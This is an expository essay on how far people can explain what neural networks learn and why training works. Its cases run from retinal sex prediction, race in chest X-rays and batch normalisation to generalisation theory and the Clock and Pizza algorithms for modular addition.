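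In June 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. In 2021, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reported in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that a separate network achieved an AUC of 0.93. The network was less accurate for patients with disease of the fovea, the small central area responsible for sharp vision, which suggests that the fovea contains some of the information.

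Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), went further and looked for differences that people could see. They trained their own network and studied two kinds of picture. One kind resembled the attention maps, and the other showed how a photograph would have to change for the network to classify it more confidently as male or female. The "more male" versions had extra tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper optic disc. The researchers derived 14 hypotheses from these pictures that they could test by measurement, for example that the optic disc is larger in men.

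They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine passed. They then tested those nine on another 400, and five passed again. In men, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more nodes (the points that mark out a vessel's branches), and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was darker.

Not every difference held up in the second test. In the first 100 photographs the optic disc was about 11% larger in men, but in the next 400 it was only 3% larger, which could easily have been chance. The differences that did hold up were small. Male eyes had 349 nodes on average and female eyes 333, but individual eyes typically differed from the average for their sex by about 55, so a doctor would be unlikely to notice the difference in ordinary practice.

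Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images. Each person saw pairs of photographs, one of a man and one of a woman, and had to pick the man. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, about what guessing would give. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, both groups had improved by about the same amount, to 65.9% and 66.2%.

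The AUC measures how often a network would pick the man from a random pair of one man and one woman, so these scores are comparable with those of networks. The people scored close to Delavari and colleagues' own network, which scored 0.66 on one set of test images and 0.73 on another, but far below Poplin and colleagues' network, which scored 0.97. Delavari and colleagues' network had learned from 3,306 images, and Poplin and colleagues' from about 1.8 million. Another group had classified 77.9% of eyes correctly by combining around 40 measurements chosen by clinicians, although it did not correct for the number of measurements it tried.

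The retina therefore contains a real regularity that people had missed and can now partly see. Most of the large network's success is still unexplained, and nobody has shown that it uses these five differences. In a later project, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) looked for sex differences in an eye disease caused by diabetes. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity and disease severity, which makes it harder for a network to use any of these as a shortcut.

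### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It became stronger than any human player, and some of its moves puzzled experts. A move that reliably helps to win is not a shortcut, because winning is the whole task. But it was unclear whether people could learn the ideas behind such moves.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for these ideas in the network's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. The researchers compared positions from a continuation it preferred with positions from a worse one, and searched for a direction in the activations along which the first group scored higher. Such a direction might correspond to a concept, like the directions researchers have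 found in language models.

Many of these concepts could have been familiar or useless, so the researchers filtered them. They discarded any concept they could explain just as well with human games as with AlphaZero's. They also trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped it choose good moves in new positions of the same kind.

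Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. But each concept that passed the filters had already helped another program play better, which was some independent evidence that it could be taught.

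The ophthalmologists had received a list of features that anyone could measure, but the grandmasters received examples and had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. A player might learn to find the right move this way and still be unable to fully explain the idea in words.

### From halicin to a class of antibiotics

A molecule can kill bacteria even if nobody knows why a neural network selected it. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Jonathan Stokes and colleagues measured how well 2,335 compounds stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They trained a network to predict this from the atoms in a molecule and the bonds between them, then used it to rank about 6,000 existing and experimental drugs. In the laboratory, 51 of the 99 highest-ranked compounds stopped the bacteria from growing. Other researchers had studied one of these, which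 the team named halicin, as a treatment for diabetes. It did not look like a typical antibiotic, but it worked against infections in mice.

Bacteria such as *E. coli* maintain a difference in acidity across their inner membrane, which they need for energy, and laboratory experiments suggested that halicin disrupts it. This explains how the drug works but not why the network ranked it so highly. The network had received no information about membranes. It had learned only which molecules stopped growth, and halicin's structure must have resembled theirs in some way.

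Four years later, Felix Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, investigated which parts of a molecule led a network to its prediction. They tested 39,312 compounds against another bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, and on human cells, then used the results to train networks to predict antibiotic activity and toxicity. The networks made predictions for about 12 million compounds. For promising ones, a program cut away parts of the molecule and looked for a smaller piece that still got a high score. Such a piece is similar to what Barceló and colleagues call a sufficient reason, although the search is not guaranteed to find the smallest one.

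These pieces let the team group the compounds into classes, where a ranking would have given only individual names. They tested 283 compounds and found a class that worked against drug-resistant strains, with good results in mice. The explanation concerned the network's score, so it could have been accurate even if the prediction was wrong, and only the experiments showed that the pattern also held in bacteria.

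### What nobody knew about Deep Patient

Deep Patient became a famous example of an unexplained network partly because of a remark by one of its makers. In *Deep Patient* (2016), Riccardo Miotto and colleagues used the records of about 700,000 patients at Mount Sinai, including diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and doctors' notes. During training, the network received records with some entries missing and learned to restore them. It then summarised each patient as a list of numbers, which a separate method used to predict which of 78 diseases the patient would develop. The average AUC was 0.773, and schizophrenia was among the diseases predicted best.

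In 2017 Joel Dudley, who led the project, told *MIT Technology Review* that his team could build such models but did not know how they worked. The magazine's article described the schizophrenia result as especially puzzling because doctors find the illness very hard to predict.

Dudley's team knew how it had trained the network and could have calculated any prediction by hand, given enough time. But it could not say which entries in a record raised the predicted risk of schizophrenia, or why those entries tend to come before the diagnosis. Someone could find the entries by changing a record and watching the prediction, much as Pomerleau did with images, and still not be able to explain the pattern.

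Deep Patient may have picked up doctors' existing suspicions of schizophrenia, since a doctor who suspects the illness may write down symptoms or prescribe drugs months before recording a diagnosis. Detecting those suspicions might be useful to a hospital, but it would not be a medical discovery. Records can also reflect treatment. Another model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively. Alternatively, Deep Patient may have found an early pattern in the illness that doctors had missed. Scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, so the case remains open.

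### Recorded race in X-rays

In a much better documented case, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using three collections of chest X-rays with more than 220,000 images each. They regard race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one. Their main networks had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new images from the same collection, and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from a different one. Radiologists generally believe that identifying race from such images is almost impossible.

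The researchers tested the obvious explanations by giving programs only some of the information:

| Information available | Highest AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.96 |
| Complete chest X-ray | 0.99 |

A network trained on a set in which the groups had equal rates of disease scored only 0.75, which fits less well with the idea that disease has little to do with the networks' correct answers. Balancing the groups may have left this network with fewer images to learn from, but the result deserves more attention than it received.

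Gichoya and colleagues also looked for the information in the images themselves. Predictions from one ninth of an X-ray were usually almost as good as those from the whole image. Even at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels, the predictions were slightly better than chance. In another experiment, the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept the fine detail. Networks trained on the filtered images still did well even when radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. The researchers could not isolate any feature responsible for the predictions.

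The researchers considered it unlikely that hospitals' working practices explained the result, since the networks also performed well at other hospitals. They added that in two of the collections, all patients were X-rayed in the same places and by the same process, "presumably independently of race". There is reason to doubt this assumption. The X-ray beam usually enters from behind when patients can stand, but often from the front when they are too ill to stand. If racial groups differ in how often each happens, a network could use signs of the patient's position to predict race.

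William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) identified technical settings such as the view position as major contributors to the prediction of race, according to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026). Lotter also found that correcting for these settings reduced a bias towards missing disease in some groups of patients.

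Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked whether a program needs the structures in the image to identify race. They counted how many pixels had each shade of grey and ignored where those pixels were. Sutariya and Petersen report that these counts were enough to identify race. Anyone trying to explain the result by a distinctive rib or lung shape may therefore be looking for the wrong kind of thing. The counts could reflect body tissue, the X-ray machine's settings, or how the hospital processed the image.

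Researchers found clearer evidence of a shortcut in ultrasound videos of the heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex accurately, including at another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. They seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large sets of patients. This makes a similar explanation more plausible for chest X-rays but does not settle the question, since predictions from X-rays did transfer between hospitals.

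*RadDiff* (2026) used a system that describes in ordinary language how two sets of X-rays differ. It selected images that a network had labelled as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence, and concluded that non-biological differences between the groups largely account for the prediction of race. Such descriptions are a good source of hypotheses, as they were for the retina, but they do not show that the network uses a particular difference. A better test would be to change that difference in the images and measure the effect on the network's predictions.

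*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn a patient's race or ethnicity from nothing but vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, so there is no image in which to look for a hidden feature.

Researchers trained these networks to predict race, which hospitals do not need them to do. The practical worry is that a network trained to diagnose disease might use race as a shortcut. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* notes that diagnostic networks can also predict age and sex, although nobody trained them to. But as with linear probes in language models, finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it.

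Gichoya and colleagues wrote that such models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different results for different groups, although their study did not establish new differences. Sutariya and Petersen are more cautious, citing work that found only small differences between racial groups in the activations of diagnostic networks. A network trained on ordinary photographs contained a similar amount of information about race, which suggests that learning to diagnose had added little. Earlier research found that networks missed disease more often in Black patients, but Sutariya and Petersen note that such gaps tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the distribution of diseases.

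Sutariya and Petersen also tested whether they could remove some of the information about race. They trained networks to diagnose disease from front-view X-rays, kept the internal weights fixed, and trained a final layer to predict race from what the networks had computed. On images from another hospital system, the AUC for race was 0.623. Cropping the images to a rectangle around the lungs lowered it to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis fell only from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis to 0.696.

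Gichoya and colleagues suspected that removing the information might be impossible. Cropping removed a little of it with almost no downside, but made no difference on new images from the hospital that had supplied the training data. Nobody has yet explained the original scores of 0.97 and above. Evidence since 2022 points increasingly to how hospitals take and process X-rays, but researchers have not shown how much of the prediction this explains, or whether anything about patients' bodies explains the rest.

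## Training and search methods that work without an agreed explanation

Explaining how a trained network works is a different task from explaining why a training method produces good networks. Someone could learn exactly how a network tells a man's retina from a woman's and still not know why gradient descent found a network that can do it. Explaining the training method matters because Lillicrap and Kording proposed the learning rule as the best available explanation of a trained network. But researchers often adopt a learning rule because it works and explain it afterwards, and some of these explanations have turned out to be wrong.

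### Batch normalisation

Networks usually train on small groups of examples called mini-batches. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added a step that adjusts the values each unit produces across a mini-batch. It subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then rescales and shifts the result by two numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, that the network learns:

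$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta$$

Suppose a unit outputs 0, 6, 8 and 14 for four images. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 5, so the normalised values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If a change in an earlier layer raises all four outputs by 100, the normalised values stay the same.

With this method, a leading image network reached its previous accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps. Several such networks combined had an error rate of 4.9% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An answer counts as wrong in this measure only if the right label is not among the five best guesses.

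Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing internal covariate shift, their term for the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs during training. Those inputs come from earlier layers, whose weights also change at every training step, so the layer has to keep adapting. Other researchers accepted this explanation. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying an important problem and proposes a different technique for removing it.

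Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation that batch normalisation helps training by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained an ordinary image network, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise shifted and stretched the values by amounts that changed at every step, which made the layers' inputs less stable than in the ordinary network. If the explanation were right, the noise should have removed the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with normalisation alone, and much better than the ordinary one.

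The same noise stopped the ordinary network from training, so unstable inputs can do harm. Batch normalisation may protect a network from them, since the next normalising layer can remove part of a shift. But normalised networks evidently don't need stable inputs to train well.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether batch normalisation reduces the shift under another definition. A layer's gradient depends on the current weights of the layers before it, so they measured how much the gradient changed when those earlier weights were updated. Batch normalisation often increased this change. In an ordinary network of 25 linear layers, the gradient barely changed. In the normalised version, the gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated, yet the network still trained better than the ordinary one.

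Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. In the cloth example from the first section, the slope of the loss changes by 8 whenever the weight changes by 1. A learning rate of 0.05 worked well. A rate of 0.3 would move the weight from 1 to 5.8, further from the correct value of 3 than it started, and later steps would move it further still. The learning rate for this loss must stay below $2/8 = 0.25$. If the slope changed more slowly, larger steps would be safe and training could go faster.

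Santurkar and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed along the direction of a training step. The difference between networks with and without batch normalisation was close to a factor of 100, especially early in training. They also proved a bound on how steep the loss can be after normalisation:

$$\|\hat{g}\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|g\|^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf{1}, g\rangle^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle g, \hat{x}\rangle^2\right)$$

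Here $g$ is the gradient with respect to a unit's values in the mini-batch without normalisation, $\hat{g}$ is the corresponding gradient with normalisation, and $m$ is the mini-batch size. The two subtracted terms can only lower the bound. The factor in front could raise it if $\sigma$ were small, but Santurkar and colleagues report that $\sigma$ tends to be large in practice.

This explanation is better supported than the old one. Other ways of normalising also smoothed the loss and brought similar gains, even though they made the layers' inputs shift more than in an ordinary network. But the theorem compares the loss with and without one normalising layer at one moment, which falls far short of proving that a whole network will train faster. The team also did not run the counterpart of its noise experiment, which would keep batch normalisation but undo the smoothing.

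One rival explanation is that batch normalisation helps by separating the length of a unit's weight vector from its direction. Doubling all the weights that feed a unit doubles its values but leaves the normalised values unchanged, so only the direction of the weights matters and $\gamma$ sets the scale. Santurkar and colleagues cite a proof that this separation speeds up training in some simple settings. *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020), a survey, lists further analyses, including some that treat batch normalisation as a way to prevent overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data).

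### The charge of alchemy

In December 2017, a few months before these results appeared, Ali Rahimi complained about batch normalisation in a talk at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He and Benjamin Recht were receiving an award there for a paper from ten years earlier. Rahimi said machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, but they also had false theories, and he did not want systems that affect health care and public debate to rest on that kind of knowledge. He said everyone repeated that batch normalisation reduced internal covariate shift, and he asked for the evidence. He called for simple experiments and simple theorems.

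Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied publicly soon afterwards that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has often come before theory, since people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. He also said the demand for theory had led most researchers to neglect neural networks for years, even though the networks worked.

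Rahimi and LeCun agreed that theory lagged behind practice but disagreed about whether this was a reason for shame. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) had described many neural network algorithms as understood "only at a heuristic level", and *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* (2018) quotes LeCun on the "unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning". LeCun's examples show that engineers need not wait for a theory, but he chose fields in which researchers eventually found a good one, unlike alchemy, in which some methods worked although the theory was wrong.

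Engineers benefited from batch normalisation for three years while believing a doubtful explanation of it, and they would have gained nothing by waiting for a better one. But the noise experiment used a standard network and a small set of images, so somebody could have run it in 2015. Meanwhile, other researchers were designing methods to remove a shift that may never have been the main problem.

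The transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer replaced one of its nonlinear steps with variants that multiply two weighted sums together, usually after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Several variants improved the results, but he offered no explanation and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Later models, including Meta's Llama, used one of these variants anyway.

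In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun recommends that scientists use machine learning to build models that predict accurately and quickly, even if they do not explain anything. This advice is easier to defend for a scientific model, whose predictions people can check one by one, than for a training method, where the explanation is supposed to help researchers decide what to try next.

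### Building blocks in genetic algorithms

Researchers had already faced a similar problem with genetic algorithms. John Holland, who developed these algorithms, thought they succeeded by finding short groups of bits that raise the score and combining them in one string through recombination. This became known as the building-block hypothesis. The idea is attractive because it explains why the algorithms use a population: different strings can solve different parts of a problem, and their descendants can inherit all the solutions.

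In the early 1990s Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland tested this on a problem they called the Royal Road, which should have suited it perfectly. Each string has 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. A block of all 1s earns 8 points and any other block earns nothing, so the best score is 64.

For comparison they used a simple form of hill climbing, which flips one random bit of a single string at a time and keeps the change unless the score goes down. The genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 evaluations on average to find the best string, whereas hill climbing needed about 6,200. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest analysed the reasons for the difference in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (1994).

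The hill climber never loses a finished block, because breaking it would lower the score. In an unfinished block most flips have no effect on the score, so the bits wander at random until all eight happen to be 1. From a random start this takes about 301 flips within the block, and only one flip in eight lands in any particular block. The time until the slowest of the eight blocks is complete is therefore about

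$$301 \times 8 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{8}\right) \approx 6{,}500$$

which is close to the measured average.

The genetic algorithm was slow because of what Mitchell and her colleagues called hitchhiking. Suppose one string completes its third block early. It scores well and leaves many descendants, which also inherit its 0s in other blocks, especially nearby ones that recombination rarely separates from the third. Soon almost every string has these 0s, so recombination can rarely replace them with 1s, and the population no longer searches the eight blocks independently.

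They also calculated how fast an ideal genetic algorithm could be. It would draw a new random string each time, save every finished block it found, and combine the saved blocks immediately. A random block has one chance in 256 of being all 1s, so the expected time is $256 \times (1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{8}) \approx 700$ evaluations, about nine times faster than hill climbing. No real genetic algorithm can do this, because it would need a description of a good block in advance, but a population that stays varied enough can come closer to this ideal.

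Building blocks can therefore work as Holland thought, under conditions that an ordinary run may not meet. Thompson's genetic algorithm found a circuit that could tell two tones apart, but that alone is no evidence that it found the circuit by combining building blocks.

### Networks that fit random labels

Recht had also taken part in an experiment as simple as the ones Rahimi was asking for. It concerned generalisation, which is a network's ability to do well on new cases as well as on those it trained on. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries, and gave each a random label. There was nothing left to learn, because a picture of a cat was as likely to have the label "lorry" as any other. They then trained several standard networks in the usual way:

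| Network | Weights | True labels: training / new images | Random labels: training / new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

The networks memorized nearly all the random labels but did no better than chance on new images. Training took only somewhat longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any tuning for the task. Small networks could even fit images made of pure noise.

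This was a problem for the standard account of generalisation, which holds that if a set of possible functions is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a function from that set that fits the training data has probably found a real pattern. One of several measures of a set's flexibility, or capacity, is Rademacher complexity, which is how well its functions can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues had shown that their networks could do this almost perfectly, so the theory gave no guarantee that the networks would generalise, yet they did when trained on true labels.

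Gradient descent reached functions that fit random labels, which counts against the explanation that it reaches only a few simple functions out of the huge range a network might be able to represent. Another common explanation was regularisation, meaning methods that discourage overfitting, such as penalising large weights. On ImageNet, switching off all the regularisers that Zhang and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on new images from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Batch normalisation did not explain the results either, since removing it from the small Inception network lowered its accuracy by less than four percentage points.

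The experiment removed the usual explanation for why networks do well, but its results do not contradict the standard theorems. Under those theorems, limited capacity is enough for a guarantee, but a highly flexible network may still do well without one.

Networks that fit random labels may also do more than memorize them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that a network sometimes learns true labels more easily after training on random ones, apparently because it has picked up properties of the images themselves. In other conditions, the earlier training does harm.

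### Double descent and the preference for simple solutions

When many functions fit the training data perfectly, the training procedure can determine which one is found without anyone intending it, as a small linear model shows. Suppose a function computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the correct output 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit perfectly, as do infinitely many others. Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) always ends at (1, 2), because the gradient changes the second weight twice as much as the first, so the weights can only move along one line. Of all the solutions, (1, 2) is also the closest to (0, 0).

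Zhang and colleagues found that this preference for small weights explains little about generalisation. On a collection of handwritten digits, preparing the images differently halved the error of a linear method from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the size of its solution grew from about 220 to 390.

The choice among perfect solutions also helps explain double descent, in which a model's error on new cases falls, rises and then falls again as the model gets larger. Textbooks describe the first fall and the rise, which happens because the model starts to fit accidents in the data. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to the second fall, which can occur once a model is large enough to fit all the training data and sometimes brings the error below its earlier minimum. A linear model with exactly as many weights as examples normally has just one perfect solution, however extreme its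 weights. With more weights there are many, and training can settle on one with less extreme weights.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this should have seemed mysterious. Double descent goes back at least to 1989, and Belkin's team also found it in methods other than neural networks. Other models can fit random labels too. Wilson's example is a polynomial with powers of $x$ up to 150 and a penalty that increases with the power. It fits a sensible curve to orderly data, because the low powers are enough, but it can also fit pure noise. He concludes that a model can safely be very flexible as long as it prefers simple solutions among those that fit.

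Wilson also points to an old theorem that does not penalise flexibility. Choose a way of compressing networks before seeing the data. If a network trained on $n$ examples compresses to $C$ bits, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 50,000 training images and compresses to 5,000 bits. With 95% confidence, its error on new images is at most 19%. If the network has instead fitted 50,000 random labels, each drawn from ten equally likely options, every label carries about 3.3 bits, so the network must almost certainly contain at least 166,000 bits. The bound is then 107%, which correctly gives no guarantee. The theorem therefore distinguishes the two cases, which capacity could not. Wilson reports that other researchers used a bound of this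 kind to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of weights, trained on the same collection of photographs that Zhang and colleagues used.

This is a strong reply to the claim that theory cannot account for such networks at all. In Wilson's words, "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". But the guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the training data. A network that detects pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital could meet this guarantee and still fail in Indiana. The theorem also takes the compressed size as given and does not explain why training finds a network that compresses well when many others would fit the training data.

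Wilson's answer is that as networks grow, the solutions that generalise take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that don't. He cites an experiment in which researchers picked weights at random until they found some that fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. If that holds widely, gradient descent is a fast way to find a good solution but not the reason it is good. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks prefer simpler solutions more strongly. He also grants that deep learning is poorly understood in other respects, such as how networks learn useful representations of their inputs. (He sets aside grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.)

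Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think the appeal to simplicity leaves a gap. The standard theorems are about a limited set of functions and hold even if every function in the set is complicated, whereas Wilson's argument is about the simplicity of the individual function that training selects. Whether a function counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it, since a code that gives one function a short description can give another a long one. The number of parameters is an unreliable measure of simplicity too. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one parameter, yet with the right value of $\alpha$ they can fit any pattern of yes-or-no labels on any number of suitably placed points.

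Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that compression bounds can give real guarantees for individual networks, but they object that such a bound is useful only if functions that fit the data also have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. This objection seems right, though it does not refute Wilson's main point. His theorem can certify a particular network once somebody has trained and compressed it, but it does not explain why photographs of cats and lorries should have a short description in a code chosen beforehand.

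Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to justify the preference for simplicity. The world itself may be simple, but they doubt that such a sweeping assumption explains much. People may collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a machine to find. Or researchers may have to give up on a general answer and justify the preference separately in each field. Sterkenburg and colleagues endorse none of these, and in August 2026 they still regarded the success of networks that fit their training data perfectly as only partly explained.

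## Explaining trained networks after the fact

Researchers can study a finished network without an agreed theory of training. They can look inside it, change parts of it, and try to work out what it computes. One of the most complete results of this kind concerns modular addition, the arithmetic people use when they add hours on a clock.

### Adding numbers on a circle

If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, in which you subtract 12 whenever the total goes past 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. It had to learn, for instance, that 80 + 50 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary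 label, so nothing in the input showed that 80 comes after 79.

The trained network arranges the numbers around a circle. It turns a number $a$ into the cosine and sine of an angle:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{113}, \qquad \sin\frac{2\pi k a}{113}$$

The whole number $k$ is called the frequency. With $k = 1$, each number would be about 3.2° further round the circle than the one before. With $k = 14$, the step is 44.6°, so the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle 14 times. As $a$ increases, both values rise and fall in waves. This network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

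The middle layers then combine the waves for the two inputs. If $w$ stands for $2\pi k/113$, two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last layer gives each candidate answer $c$ from 0 to 112 a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

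This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network needs no separate step to subtract 113, because a difference of 113 is a whole number of turns, which leads back to the same point.

For 80 + 50 and $k = 14$, leaving out whole turns, 80 is at 328.1° and 50 is at 70.1°. The cosine and sine are 0.849 and −0.528 for 80, and 0.341 and 0.940 for 50. The identities give

$$0.849 \times 0.341 + 0.528 \times 0.940 \approx 0.79, \qquad -0.528 \times 0.341 + 0.849 \times 0.940 \approx 0.62$$

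These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is where 17 lies on this circle. Three of the candidates then score as follows, if all five frequencies count equally:

| Candidate | Score for $k = 14$ | Total for all five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

With only one frequency, 25 would almost tie with the right answer, 17, because eight steps of 44.6° come to nearly a full turn. Other frequencies put 25 far from 17, so the total separates them clearly.

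Nanda and colleagues noticed that values throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves, which suggested the algorithm. They then tested it by ablation, removing a part and measuring how the loss changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

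They also tested the link between the middle layers and the output. According to the explanation, only ten directions in the activations should affect the output, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The loss halved when they kept only these ten directions, and rose to 5.27 when they removed them and kept everything else. Giving all 113 answers the same probability would result in a lower loss, 4.73. Finally, they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with short trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

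This is about as good as mechanistic explanations currently get, because the formulas can replace the parts of the network they describe. It is not quite complete, since the formulas do not cover the other 79 neurons and about 5% of the variation in the output scores does not fit the predicted waves. But the network often did better without these unexplained parts, so most of them are probably noise.

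### Why the network generalised so late

The same network showed grokking, the delayed generalisation that Wilson set aside. It soon got all its training pairs right but failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the new pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they looked for them in earlier versions. They measured how well each version did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising, and removing the frequencies made little difference. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers to the training pairs depended more and more on the frequencies, although its performance on new pairs hardly changed. From then until about pass 14,000, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new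 pairs rose sharply.

The probable cause is weight decay, a common training technique that pulls every weight towards zero. After the network has fitted its training data, it can still shrink its weights by replacing many memorised answers with one circuit that handles all pairs. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, performance on training pairs and new pairs improved together, without a delay.

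So the sudden improvement came at the end of a gradual process that the accuracy figures did not show. Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when it would happen, though, and their measurements apply only to small networks doing this task. They also left open how training arrives at particular frequencies from random weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes up this question for two-layer networks and attributes the waves to a "lottery ticket mechanism", researchers' name for the idea that some random starting weights happen to be close to something useful.

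### The same circle with a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can solve the same problem in different ways. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, while the other could not adjust its attention, which determines how much a transformer draws on each part of its input. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. The standard one used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

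The Pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction halfway between 12 and 1. Doubling that angle, measured from 12, gives 1, the correct sum. The Pizza needs only absolute values, whereas the Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU units, since $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$.

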